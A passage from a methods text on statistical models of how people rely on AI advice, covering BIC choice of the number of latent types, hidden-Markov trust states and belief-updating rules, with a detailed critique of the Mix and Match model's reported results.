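The researcher has to choose the number of types before running EM. Comparing likelihoods alone is not enough to choose it, because adding a type never makes the best fit worse. The extra type can always duplicate an existing one. Researchers therefore usually compare models using a score that includes a penalty for each parameter.

### The Bayesian information criterion

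The most common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 log L + P log S

L is the maximised likelihood, P is the number of parameters and S is the sample size. Lower scores are better. The earlier example had six people who each faced ten disagreement trials. A one-type model of their decisions has one parameter, the switch rate. A two-type model has three parameters, which are a switch rate for each type and the share of people in one of the types. The table shows the scores when S is the number of decisions (60) and when it is the number of people (6).

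| Types | Parameters | Log-likelihood | BIC (60 decisions) | BIC (6 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −41.56 | 87.2 | 84.9 |
| 2 | 3 | −32.69 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| 3 | 5 | −32.69 | 85.8 | 74.3 |

The two-type model is the best choice either way. Adding a third type doesn't improve the fit at all, because the counts within each of the two groups already vary less than we would expect by chance.

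In larger studies, the choice of S can change the number of types selected. The loan experiment had 404 participants and 16,160 decisions. An extra Mix and Match type for that task adds at least 11 parameters (eight for judging loans, two for using advice and one for the type's share). To lower the BIC, the extra type must raise the log-likelihood by at least 53 if S is the number of decisions, but by only 33 if S is the number of people.

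If each person keeps one type throughout, S should be the number of people. More decisions from Ana help us identify her type, but not how many types the population contains. Perez Alonso, Vermunt and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting the Number of Clusters in Mixture Multigroup Structural Equation Modeling*, tested both choices of S on 14,400 simulated data sets with a similar structure. They sorted groups, such as countries, into clusters. Their groups correspond to our people, and the members of each group to a person's decisions. BIC found the right number of clusters 63% of the time when S was the number of groups and 54% when it was the number of individual observations. It chose too few clusters 26% of the time with groups and 44% with observations.

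Lu and colleagues count decisions, which fits their assumption that every decision has its own mixture of types. But if each person keeps one type, counting decisions makes the criterion more likely to miss some types.

### Why one type must be a candidate

Suppose that six other people switch 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4 times out of ten. With the number of decisions as the sample size, BIC is 87.3 for one type, 95.5 for two and 103.7 for three. A researcher who didn't test the one-type model would choose two types, and might then describe "high-reliance" and "low-reliance" groups in a population where everybody behaves alike.

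Some selection methods can never choose a single cluster. One is the convex hull method, which performed best in the simulations by Perez Alonso and colleagues, at 77% correct. It looks for the point where adding clusters stops improving the fit much. It compares each model with a simpler one, so it cannot choose the one-cluster model. That limitation did not lower its accuracy in the main simulations, because every population had two or four clusters.

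In a very large sample, even a trivial improvement in fit can also outweigh the penalty for adding a class. Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, classified a million records. They included the one-class model and decided before the analysis not to add a class on the basis of sample size or p values alone. They mainly asked whether a new class showed a new combination of behaviours or only subdivided an existing class. For reliance, people in a third type would have to use advice differently from those in the first two, rather than just be slightly less keen than others who usually follow it.

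### How a continuum can look like types

Even when a one-type model clearly fails, there may not be several types, because people's switch rates may vary smoothly. Suppose the proportion of people at each switch rate falls steadily as the rate rises from 0, reaching zero at a rate of 1. This population contains no groups, but if each person faces three disagreement trials, 40% will never switch, 30% will switch once, 20% twice and 10% three times.

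A two-type model reproduces those percentages exactly. It gives just under two-thirds of people a switch rate of 0.16 and the rest a rate of 0.64. With three trials per person, no number of participants could show that these two types don't exist. The same is true of five types and nine trials, whatever the shape of the smooth spread, because the model's five rates and four independent shares can match all nine independent proportions.

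When each person completes ten trials, the number of types BIC selects depends on how many people take part. It would usually select two types for a sample of 30 people from this population and three for a sample of 300. The larger sample has enough data to show that two types don't quite fit, and the model can correct the shape of the fitted distribution only by adding a third.

*Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) proves that if the assumed shape of each component in a Bayesian mixture is even slightly wrong, then under mild conditions the posterior probability of any particular number of components goes to zero as the data grow, and the model keeps adding components. The theorem covers bell curves, among other shapes. It doesn't directly cover switch counts from a fixed number of trials, where a limited number of types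 can fit any smooth spread perfectly, but the practical danger of adding too many types is the same up to that limit.

A mixture should therefore be compared with a hierarchical model, like the one fitted to the blurred-image experiment, as well as with a one-type model. For the six people, we can let the switch rate follow a Beta distribution, which has two parameters and can be flat, skewed or U-shaped. Its maximum log-likelihood is about −35.16. With the number of decisions as the sample size, its BIC is 78.5, against 77.7 for two types. With the number of people as the sample size, the scores are 73.9 and 70.7. The data are strong evidence against everybody having the same switch rate, but only weak evidence for two types over a continuum, even though the counts seem to fall into two obvious clusters.

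This comparison is fair only if the hierarchical model can represent the shape of the real distribution. If it assumes a symmetrical distribution and the real one is skewed, a mixture may do better simply because it can represent the skew.

### Simulating the rival explanations

Simulation can show whether the whole procedure would find types where none exist. We fit the hierarchical model to the real data, then use it to simulate many experiments with the same numbers of people and trials. We choose the number of types in each simulation as we did for the real experiment. If the simulations often produce three types, finding three in the real data is weak evidence for types. A better measure is how far the mixture outperforms the hierarchical model, and this margin should be larger in the real data than in nearly all the simulations.

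We also need to simulate from the fitted types to see whether the procedure recovers their number, rates and shares. Perez Alonso and colleagues combined both checks by adding smooth variation inside their simulated clusters. BIC (with S as the number of groups) chose too many clusters in 1% of data sets without this variation and in 33% with the largest amount they tried. More data per group made this error more common, because small differences became easier to detect. BIC never chose too many clusters with 50 members per group, but did so 30% of the time with 200.

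They also gave the method the true number of clusters and checked whether it put groups in the correct ones. They measured this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. The index averaged 0.98 in data sets where BIC had found the right number of clusters and about 0.86 where it had not. So poor recovery of simulated people's types is also a reason to doubt the number of types.

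### Predicting people left out of the fitting

If the types are real, a model that includes them should predict the decisions of people who weren't in the data used to fit it. The test must leave out all of a person's decisions and then score them together. The one-type and two-type models of the six people both predict a switch with probability 0.52 on a newcomer's first disagreement trial, so that decision alone can't separate them. But if the newcomer switches nine times and then stays once, the two-type model gives that sequence a probability of 0.016 and the one-type model 0.0013. The two-type model does better because it predicts that a person who has switched several times will probably switch again.

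Wang and colleagues tested their loan models on participants whose decisions were all left out of training. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, instead put half of each person's decisions in the training set and half in the test set. This suited their purpose because they were fitting separate parameters to each person and wanted to predict other decisions by the same people.

Lu and colleagues randomly assigned 80% of the data to the training set and 20% to the test set. Most participants and most applicants in the loan task would therefore appear in both sets. Participants saw 40 applicants each from a pool of 1,000, which means about 13 training decisions for every applicant in the test set. Mix and Match finds a new decision's type weights by looking for similar cases, so it could often find the same applicant. The test measures how well the model fills gaps in an existing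 data set, but not how well it would do with new people or new cases.

### How well Mix and Match predicted decisions

Lu and colleagues compared Mix and Match with four standard machine-learning models, a prospect-theory model and the confidence-threshold rule, using log score, accuracy and F1. The log score is the average of −log(probability the model gave to the person's actual decision), so lower is better, and a model that always assigns 50% scores 0.693. Accuracy is the fraction of decisions predicted correctly. F1 combines the fraction of the model's predictions of one answer that were correct with the fraction of actual cases of that answer that it predicted.

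| Task | Measure | Mix and Match | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Log score | 0.491 | 0.515 (logistic regression) |
| Loan | Accuracy | 0.632 | 0.646 (support vector machine) |
| Loan | F1 | 0.774 | 0.740 (logistic regression) |
| Diabetes | Log score | 0.413 | 0.446 (logistic regression) |
| Diabetes | Accuracy | 0.770 | 0.754 (support vector machine) |
| Diabetes | F1 | 0.762 | 0.758 (support vector machine) |
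| Income | Log score | 0.656 | 0.704 (neural network) |
| Income | Accuracy | 0.805 | 0.826 (random forest) |
| Income | F1 | 0.913 | 0.903 (random forest) |

Lu and colleagues write in their abstract that Mix and Match "consistently outperforms" the baselines. It did so on log score and F1, but it had the best accuracy only for diabetes.

F1 can never exceed 2A/(1 + A), where A is accuracy, because every error lowers it. For the income task, an accuracy of 0.805 limits F1 to 0.892, so the reported 0.913 cannot be right, even as an average over five runs. For the loan task, the reported F1 equals the limit, 0.774. A model reaches the limit when all its correct predictions are of the same answer, as happens if it predicts that answer every time. The high F1 on loans is therefore not evidence that the model could distinguish cases where people would accept advice from cases where they would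 reject it.

The income log scores are also poor. Every baseline with a log score did worse than 0.693, the score for always predicting 50%, and Mix and Match did only slightly better. A model that was right 80.5% of the time and gave every prediction a probability of 80.5% would score 0.49. The random forest would score 0.46 if it gave every prediction a probability equal to its own accuracy. Mix and Match's lead here seems to come from being less overconfident than the baselines rather than from predicting the decisions more accurately.

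Li and colleagues, who ran the diabetes experiment, published five log scores for a condition in which people answered before seeing the advice: 0.446, 0.472, 0.554, 0.461 and 0.413. Mix and Match reports the same five numbers in the same order. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the two papers split the data differently and two of the five models are different, including the new model that each paper proposes. A copying error could explain the match. Until somebody resolves the matter, these scores are not good evidence for either paper's new model.

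That leaves the accuracy on diabetes and the log score on loans. In Li and colleagues' study, 50 participants saw the recommendation and its confidence immediately, and each judged 30 patients. If Lu and colleagues used this group, each test set contained 300 decisions, and the lead in accuracy is about five decisions. On loans, the log scores mean that Mix and Match gave people's actual decisions a typical probability of 61%, compared with 60% for logistic regression.

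### Whether several types produced the gain

Even if Mix and Match reliably outperformed these baselines, that wouldn't show that using several types was the reason, because it differs from them in other ways. It estimates people's own judgements, averages them with the AI's confidence and adjusts the type weights to each case. Lu and colleagues describe the prospect-theory baseline as using only the AI's confidence, although Wang and colleagues had already found that adding the person's own judgement improved predictions.

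Lu and colleagues did not test Mix and Match with one type. They tried two to six types and chose the number with the lowest BIC. For diabetes and income, they chose two, the smallest number they tried, so one type might have scored even lower. For loans, they chose three, which makes it less likely that one type would have scored best, but continuous variation between people could have produced the extra types.

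A second useful comparison would keep the types but give them the same shares for every case. Suppose everybody follows the AI on small loans and trusts their own judgement on large ones. Mix and Match could represent this single strategy as two types, with weights that depend on the loan amount. If fixing the shares made predictions much worse, the gain would come from letting the shares vary by case, not from differences between people.

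Lu and colleagues count each type's parameters in their BIC penalty, but don't say whether they also count the weights that every decision has. They can't have counted all the weights, because if they had, three types could never have had a lower BIC than two. Each extra type needs another weight for every decision, and with about 13,000 training decisions, each additional parameter adds 9.5 to the BIC. Turning a 50% prediction into a perfect one lowers it by only 1.4.

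Leaving the weights out of the parameter count is correct if the likelihood averages over them, as in an ordinary mixture, where the shares and type parameters determine every responsibility. It is a serious error if the likelihood uses weights fitted separately to each decision. A model with one type that always accepts and another that always rejects could then fit any data perfectly, because each decision could be assigned to the type that matches it. Lu and colleagues don't specify which likelihood they used. Researchers who repeat the analysis should report which one they use, along with the BIC for every number of types from one upwards.

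### Inferring what people would have decided alone

To check Mix and Match's estimates of unaided judgement, Lu and colleagues used decisions by 211 people who had assessed loans and 53 who had assessed diabetes patients, all without AI. They trained a conventional model (a random forest for loans, a logistic regression for diabetes) on a share of these decisions that rose from 10% to 90%, and tested it on the rest. Mix and Match, trained only on assisted decisions, predicted the same test decisions with a weighted blend of its types' judgements.

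Mix and Match and the conventional model were about equally accurate, and Mix and Match was more accurate when the conventional model had few decisions to learn from. For loans, this comparison was a harder test than the random split, because the people and the applicants were both new to Mix and Match. The result suggests that researchers who already have plenty of assisted decisions may not need a large separate study of unaided ones.

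The comparison is uneven, however. Ten percent of the loan data is about 840 unaided decisions, whereas the assisted experiment produced 16,160 decisions. The diabetes benchmark was also modest, since Li and colleagues predicted only 67% of unaided decisions correctly in their own analysis.

A further control would be to compare Mix and Match with an ordinary logistic regression trained on assisted decisions, using only the features of the case. People often give the same answer with and without advice, so this regression might predict unaided decisions equally well. If Mix and Match separates a person's judgement from the AI's influence, it should predict those decisions more accurately than the regression, especially on cases where the AI's advice differs from what most people decide alone.

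## Deciding whether a type belongs to a person or to a moment

A mixture model can assign types to people or to single decisions, and the choice changes what a type's share means. A 30% share may mean that 30% of people belong to the type, or that everybody decides that way 30% of the time. People may also change type as they gain experience with the AI.

### Three structures with the same acceptance rate

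Suppose there are two reliance strategies. On disagreement trials, the high-reliance strategy accepts the AI's recommendation 90% of the time and the low-reliance strategy accepts it 10% of the time. People could use these strategies in three ways:

- Each person has a fixed type. Half the people always use the high-reliance strategy and the other half always use the low-reliance one.
- Each decision has its own type. Before every decision, each person picks one of the two strategies at random.
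- Each person has a hidden state that can change. People start with either strategy at random, and before each new decision they have a 10% chance of changing to the other.

The overall acceptance rate is 50% in all three cases. We can tell them apart by checking whether two decisions by the same person match, meaning that the person accepted both recommendations or rejected both. The table shows how often they would match.

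| Trials between the two decisions | Fixed type | New type for each decision | Changing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 50% | 76% |
| 5 | 82% | 50% | 60% |
| 10 | 82% | 50% | 53% |
| 20 | 82% | 50% | 50% |

If a person's type is fixed, their first decision predicts their twentieth as well as it predicts their second, but if they move between states, the prediction gets weaker as the gap between decisions grows.

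If people pick a new strategy for each decision, their decisions look exactly like coin tosses, and a one-type model with a 50% acceptance rate fits just as well. Evidence for types that change with every decision must therefore come from how acceptance varies with features of the case, such as the AI's confidence. How reliable that evidence is depends on how accurate the formula assumed for each type is.

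The excess-spread test can't distinguish fixed types from changing states because it uses only each person's total. Over ten trials, the changing states in this example give a variance ratio of 3.8, and fixed types with acceptance rates of 22% and 78% would give the same ratio.

The order of a person's decisions distinguishes a fixed type from a changing state. We can count how often consecutive decisions by the same person match, then shuffle each person's decisions many times and count again. If types are fixed, shuffling makes no difference on average, but if people change state, it lowers the count. Each participant should see the cases in a different random order. Otherwise, a run of high-confidence recommendations could make a participant accept several times in a row even though their strategy never changed.

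### What the Mix and Match shares count

The difference between fixed types and types for each decision also appears in the likelihood. With fixed types, the probability of one person's decisions is:

Σₖ shareₖ × Πₜ p(decision t | type k)

Πₜ means a product over that person's decisions. If each decision has its own type, the sum and the product change places:

Πₜ Σₖ shareₖ × p(decision t | type k)

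Suppose somebody accepts on all ten disagreement trials. With the two strategies above, the first formula gives this sequence a probability of 0.17 and the second gives it 0.001. A data set with many such people would therefore be strong evidence for fixed types.

The Mix and Match model uses the second structure, except that its shares can differ from case to case. Lu and colleagues train it on a set of decisions, and their formulas don't include who made each one. If we reassigned the 16,160 loan decisions to the 404 participants at random, training would produce the same types and shares.

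The shares are therefore fractions of decisions, not of people, but Lu and colleagues label them "Percentage in Population" and describe the type with a share of 0.87 in the income task as the majority of decision-makers. That share could mean that 87% of people always decide this way, or that everybody does so in 87% of cases. Because the model can't distinguish these possibilities, it supports claims about how decisions are made but doesn't show that there are different kinds of people.

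Lu and colleagues allow one person several strategies because the same individual may behave differently depending on the context or task. This is plausible, but a person's behaviour can also change while their strategy stays the same. *Algorithm, expert, or both* reports an experiment in which people could revise an initial decision after seeing an AI's advice. Each extra point of confidence in that decision, on a scale from 0 to 100, made a revision about half a percentage point less likely. Carla would show this pattern while using the same strategy throughout.

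Researchers could help settle the question by refitting the model to the Mix and Match data with one type per person and comparing it with the original on people left out of the fitting. If the fixed-type version predicted those people's sequences of decisions better, that would give some support to the claim that types belong to people.

### Trust as a hidden state

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used the third structure. Their hidden Markov model assumes that each person is in one of several trust states, which nobody observes directly, and that the next state depends on the current one. The model has three parts:

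- The starting state depends on the person's background and the first case.
- The chance of moving from one state to another depends on the current case, the penalty for errors and the outcome of the previous decision.
- The probability of accepting a recommendation depends on the present state, and again on the case, the penalty and the previous outcome.

Each decision has four possible outcomes, because the person can accept or reject the recommendation and the AI can be right or wrong. If people never move between states, the model becomes a mixture of fixed types. If the next state doesn't depend on the current one, each decision has its own type. The model can also represent types that change over time but depend on the previous type. The estimated probabilities of moving between states show which of these three structures is closest to the data.

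The data came from 245 online participants, who each saw 20 people and judged whether each one earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI gave a recommendation without a confidence score, and it was right on 15 of each participant's 20 cases. The points for right and wrong decisions were the same as in the loan experiment, with 127 participants facing the smaller penalty and 118 the larger one. Everyone learned after each decision whether it was correct. Li and colleagues tried two to six states and chose three using BIC.

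They tested the model on participants left out of the fitting and compared it with five alternatives:

- a logistic regression;
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees;
- an LSTM, a neural network for sequences;
- a utility model that estimated the AI's reliability from its past accuracy, with recent outcomes counting for more;
- a model with a fixed formula for how trust changes.

The hidden Markov model predicted individual decisions better than all five alternatives. The fixed-formula model sometimes matched it in predicting the share of the group that would accept, but was clearly worse at predicting individual decisions.

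This comparison largely avoids one weakness of the Mix and Match tests. With a single state, the hidden Markov model would be a logistic regression on the case, the penalty and the previous outcome. The logistic baseline used all of these plus the person's background, so it is a fair substitute for a one-type model.

However, the comparison does not include a mixture of fixed types. The hidden Markov model infers a person's state from all their earlier decisions, whereas the logistic regression uses only the last outcome. A fixed-type model would also use a person's history, so it might have had much of the same advantage without assuming that anybody changes. Better evidence for change comes from another test, in which predictions became significantly worse when Li and colleagues removed the previous outcome from the part of the model that governs moves between states.

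The researchers named the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted recommendations. They didn't ask participants how much they trusted the AI. They also didn't record participants' own answers before showing them the AI's, so a person could seem to be in the high-trust state partly because they kept reaching the same answer independently.

Some effects of outcomes are what we would expect if the states reflect trust. People in the high state who had just accepted a recommendation were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the AI had been right than if it had been wrong. Those in the medium state were 12 points less likely to drop to the low state if the AI had been right.

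People in the low state were 23 percentage points less likely to move up to medium after accepting correct advice than after accepting wrong advice, the opposite of what we would expect. The previous outcome also affects acceptance directly in this model, so a move to a lower state may only offset part of that direct effect. A change of state therefore doesn't show by itself whether someone has become more or less willing to accept advice.

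Higher stakes made the states slightly more stable. With the larger penalty, the chance of staying in the same state was 1.6 percentage points higher for the low state, 4.3 for the medium state and 2.6 for the high state. Li and colleagues conclude that trust is steadier when more is at stake, but the differences are small and reported without margins of error.

### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

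Another group of studies asks people to report their trust after every trial and then sorts them by how it changes. The method comes from Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*. They predict a person's trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, with two running totals:

predicted trust = α / (α + β)

Each success by the machine adds wˢ to α, and each failure adds wᶠ to β. Suppose α starts at 6 and β at 4, with wˢ = 1 and wᶠ = 2. Predicted trust starts at 0.60. A success would raise it to 0.64, and a failure would lower it to 0.50. After 40 successes and 10 failures, α is 46, β is 24 and predicted trust is 0.66. Another failure would now lower it by about 2 percentage points, compared with 10 at the start.

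The two totals define a Beta distribution. If both weights were 1, the update would be the standard Bayesian update for a success rate. Unequal weights let failures count for more than successes, as they usually do in studies of trust. Guo and Yang estimate the two starting totals and the two weights separately for each person.

The researchers applied the model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones. It predicted most people's trust well, but some people's reports departed widely from the predictions, and four people almost always reported very low trust. They then used k-means to cluster the participants on two features chosen to capture these exceptions: the model's prediction error for each person and the average logarithm of the trust that person reported. The logarithm emphasises very low values, so the difference between trust of 0.01 and 0.1 counts for slightly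 more than that between 0.1 and 0.9.

This produced three clusters. "Bayesian decision makers" have a small prediction error and fairly high trust, "disbelievers" have a small error and low trust, and "oscillators" have a large error.

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three clusters among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses for threats. Before each search, a drone recommended whether to send in an armoured robot. Sending the robot was safe but took about ten seconds. In the model, the drone's advice was a success if following it would have brought a better immediate result than doing the opposite. Oscillators reported more frustration afterwards than Bayesian decision makers.

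A larger study followed, with 130 people and 100 trials each. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, asked participants to keep a drifting circle centred on a screen while an automated detector warned them of threats in drone photographs. They could check the photographs themselves, but only by leaving the tracking task. The detector was right on 62% to 70% of trials, depending on the group.

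| Cluster | People | Average prediction error | Followed the detector without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 0.057 | 42% of trials |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 0.064 | 18% of trials |
| Oscillators | 14 | 0.243 | 40% of trials |

Disbelievers behaved differently from the others, but oscillators were about as likely as Bayesian decision makers to follow the detector without checking. People with different types of trust therefore do not necessarily use different reliance strategies.

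Chung and Yang report that all three types appeared at every level of reliability. This is weak evidence that the types are general, because k-means always returns as many groups as the analyst specifies. The sizes of the clusters also did not differ significantly between levels, but with only 14 oscillators spread over five levels, the study could have detected only a large difference.

The oscillators are a particularly doubtful type because they are defined partly by the model's failure to predict them. Their average fitted weights are 0.04 for a success and 0.07 for a failure, with starting totals of 3.8 and 3.5. For a person with these values, the model would predict trust of about 0.52 at the start and 0.53 after 100 trials. It in effect predicts constant trust and treats the variation in their reports as error.

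People could depart from that line for different reasons. Some might react only to the latest outcome, some might change their minds once halfway through, and others might move the slider carelessly.

Some oscillators might also be reacting sensibly to the difference between false alarms and misses, which Chung and Yang acknowledge their model doesn't separate. In the group with 62% reliability, the detector's "Danger" alerts were right 8 times out of 44 and its "Clear" signals 54 times out of 56. Someone who trusted "Clear" and distrusted "Danger" could report sharply changing trust while following one stable rule. A better test for oscillators would measure the changes in trust directly and check whether they follow the machine's successes and failures.

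### Whether types last

All three studies observed each person in a single session of about an hour or less, so they can't show whether an oscillator would still be one the next day. People may not keep the same pattern even within one session. In the colour-judgement experiment by Love and colleagues, the straight-line strategy fitted many people best in the first phase but no longer did by the last.

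Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that how people rely on AI depends on both the person and the moment. For *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computing students, to inspect an AI's answers to questions about seven short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but check the result, or delegate fully.

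The analysis separated each person's average trust from how their trust varied around that average. When someone's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. People also differed consistently in ways that trust didn't explain, and one standard deviation of that difference shifted the choice as much as 1.6 points of trust did. The odds also rose by about 22% with each further task, although some participants saw the videos in a fixed order, which makes the effect of experience hard to separate from that of the content. The choices were intentions for a future task, and a session took only about 15 minutes, so the consistent differences between people may not last.

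*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) suggests that reliance may depend more on "momentary assessments of the advice" than on the person. How often people asked for advice depended on their general beliefs about AI, but how far they relied on it was largely unrelated to their attitudes, age, gender or education. However, people can have stable strategies that are unrelated to their age or attitudes. Testing for these requires repeated decisions from the same people.

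Over several weeks, people's attitudes can move in opposite directions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) compared what 67 people wrote about an AI assistant at the start and end of a four-week study, and sorted them into five trajectories. Eighteen people began as sceptics and became more confident in the AI, while others began open to its help and later insisted on their independence. An average could hide both changes. So although *Algorithm, expert, or both* found no overall trend in reliance among people who got no feedback, each person's reliance may still have changed. However, the five trajectories are based on people's descriptions of themselves, not on a model of their decisions.

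The most direct evidence on repeated decisions comes from a study of advice given by humans. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people the same task twice, two weeks apart. On each of 153 trials, participants predicted the result of a lottery after seeing the true odds and a video of an adviser, whose advice was sometimes misleading. The researchers measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if people's scores are identical both times and near 0 if their first scores don't help predict their second. Most measures had a correlation below 0.5, including how often people followed the advice and how much weight they gave it.

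Many people can change type even when the correlation is 0.5. If there were two equally common types and no measurement error, 75% of people would keep their type, compared with 50% by chance.

Imprecise measurement can also lower the correlation. To check this, Karvelis and colleagues ran a parameter-recovery test on simulated people who never change. The test recovered the weight given to advice fairly well, with a correlation above 0.7, so much of the weight's instability in the real data probably came from people changing. The researchers suggest mood, motivation and energy as possible causes but didn't measure them. People also followed the advice more in the second session, though this general shift explained very little of the low correlation.

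Reliance on an AI may be more stable than this, because the adviser in the task was sometimes deceptive and participants had to keep reconsidering the adviser's motives. An equivalent study of AI advice should also measure people's unaided judgement each time, because someone who has become better at the task may reject more advice two weeks later while still using the same strategy. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) treats skill and the tendency to rely on AI as separate parts of a person's state, and using the system can change either.

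## What fitted types say about how people take AI advice

Lu and colleagues report seven types for the Mix and Match model across their three tasks. The table shows each type's perceived penalty β, its sensitivity δ and its share of decisions. The last three columns, calculated from the acceptance formula, give the steepness δ(1 + β) and the probabilities that the type accepts a recommendation when the combined confidence c is 0.4 and 0.6.

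| Task | Type | β | δ | Share | Steepness | Accepts at c = 0.4 | Accepts at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | I | 0.81 | 2.41 | 26% | 4.4 | 29% | 71% |
| Diabetes | II | 0.92 | 4.72 | 74% | 9.1 | 14% | 86% |
| Loan | I | 0.44 | 3.24 | 29% | 4.7 | 28% | 72% |
| Loan | II | 0.52 | 4.73 | 38% | 7.2 | 19% | 81% |
| Loan | III | 0.66 | 7.25 | 33% | 12.0 | 8% | 92% |
| Income | I | 0.61 | 1.83 | 13% | 2.9 | 36% | 64% |
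| Income | II | 0.93 | 4.40 | 87% | 8.5 | 15% | 85% |

### More trusting or just noisier

Lu and colleagues call Type I, which has the flattest curve in each task, "more trusting", but "noisier" would be a better name. In the diabetes task, Type I accepts 29% of recommendations at c = 0.4 and 71% at c = 0.6, while Type II accepts 14% and 86%. Accepting more at c = 0.4 doesn't show trust, because somebody who tossed a coin for every decision would accept half the recommendations there, more than any of the seven types.

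Type I could even accept fewer recommendations overall. Suppose people agree with the AI on two-thirds of cases, where c is 0.7, and disagree on the rest, where c is 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The "trusting" diabetes type would accept 73% of recommendations and the "cautious" one 82%.

People who actually trusted the AI more would start accepting its advice at a lower value of c, but all seven curves reach 50% at the same value of c. Li and colleagues' model for the diabetes experiment does have trust parameters. Positive values shift a person's judgement towards the AI's answer, and negative values shift it away.

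### Whether the task changes the mix

One type accounts for most decisions about diabetes and income, while the three loan types are about equally common. Lu and colleagues conclude that the context of a decision influences how people make it, but this difference arises mainly because the loan task has three types. Loan Types II and III both have a steepness above 7, like the majority types in the other two tasks. Together they account for 71% of loan decisions, while the majority type accounts for 74% of diabetes decisions and 87% of income decisions.

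The loan experiment may have produced an extra type simply because it had two penalty groups. Lu and colleagues suggest instead that loan profiles gave people more detailed information, but the income profiles also had seven features and produced only two types. Wang and colleagues set β at 0.5 for one penalty group and 2 for the other, so people with the same sensitivity would differ in steepness by a factor of two between the groups. If Lu and colleagues pooled the groups, the extra type could partly reflect which group people were in. A model that included each person's actual penalty could test this.

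The three data sets also came from different experiments with different participants, so the mix could vary with the people or the set-up even if the subject of the decision made no difference. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would need to give the same people several tasks under the same rules.

### Whether most people fear errors

Lu and colleagues also conclude that most decision-makers perceive high penalties for errors and are highly sensitive to differences in utility. This fits the diabetes and income results, if we read the shares as fractions of decisions. But for loans, the type with the highest penalty and sensitivity has a share of only 33%. Adding Type II makes a majority, but its β of 0.52 is lower than that of the supposedly less cautious type in both other tasks. So a "high" penalty is high only relative to the other types in the same task.

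Third, penalty and sensitivity rise together within each task. If the two were unrelated, they would still put the types in the same order in all three tasks about once in 24 times (1/2 × 1/6 × 1/2). Across all seven types, the correlation is only about 0.10. Loan Type III, for example, has the highest sensitivity but a lower penalty than either diabetes type. The fitting procedure could also have produced the pattern within tasks, because the decisions determine only the product δ(1 + β).

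The steepness values are safer to interpret. If the model's estimates of people's own judgements are accurate, between 71% and 87% of decisions in each task came from types that responded fairly sharply to the combined confidence.

### Recording beliefs before and after advice

A more recent experiment recorded people's own judgements instead of inferring them. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed each of 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces. "DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process that produces the AI's recommendations. For each photograph, participants used a slider to report the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw an AI recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", with no confidence score, and could revise their answer.

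Half the people in the photographs were over 21. Participants got no feedback during the task. At the end, the researchers picked one report at random, made either before or after the advice, and used it to set the chance of a $6 bonus. The scoring rule gave participants the best chance of winning if they reported their beliefs truthfully.

The AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants' first beliefs were on the correct side of 50% for 61.8% of photographs, and their final beliefs for 66.2%. The advice helped them, but much less than if they had always followed it.

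In 78.6% of cases, participants left their belief unchanged. Like Ben, 32 people (8.5%) never changed theirs. Their first beliefs were right 61.1% of the time, compared with 61.8% for everyone else, so greater skill at the task doesn't explain why they ignored the AI.

People with an extreme first belief barely changed it when the AI agreed, but changed it substantially when the AI disagreed. Those who had put the probability of "over 21" at 90% or more changed it by less than 1 percentage point on average when the AI agreed. Those who had put it at 10% or less raised it from 2.5% to 31.8% on average after the recommendation "More likely Over 21". People whose first belief was between 40% and 50% raised it by only about 8 points after the same recommendation.

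Kovach and colleagues found similar patterns in other data. In an experiment where radiologists received probabilities from an AI, strong predictions that contradicted an extreme belief also produced the largest changes. In data from Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), people responded similarly to advice labelled "human" and advice labelled "AI", so these patterns may describe how people take advice in general.

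### Three rules for changing a belief

Suppose a participant thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody is over 21, and the AI's advice is "More likely Over 21". Kovach and colleagues compared three main rules for what the participant should now believe.

The quasi-Bayesian rule starts from Bayes' theorem. The AI says "More likely Over 21" for 82.5% of people who are over 21 and 30% of people who are under 21. This recommendation therefore multiplies the odds of "over 21" by 2.75. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying these by 2.75 gives a new probability of 23%. The quasi-Bayesian version lets people give too much or too little weight to their first belief and to the recommendation, and lean towards one answer. With the values fitted to the pooled data:

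final odds = (first odds)^0.78 × 2.75^0.51 × e^0.14

The final probability is 26%. The exponent on the recommendation is lower than the one on the first belief, which Kovach and colleagues interpret as underweighting the AI.

Under the contraction rule, each recommendation has an associated typical belief, and people move a fixed fraction of the way from their initial belief towards that typical belief. In the pooled data, the typical belief for "More likely Over 21" is 85% and the fraction is 0.30. A participant who starts at 10% therefore ends up at 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 85%, or 32.5%.

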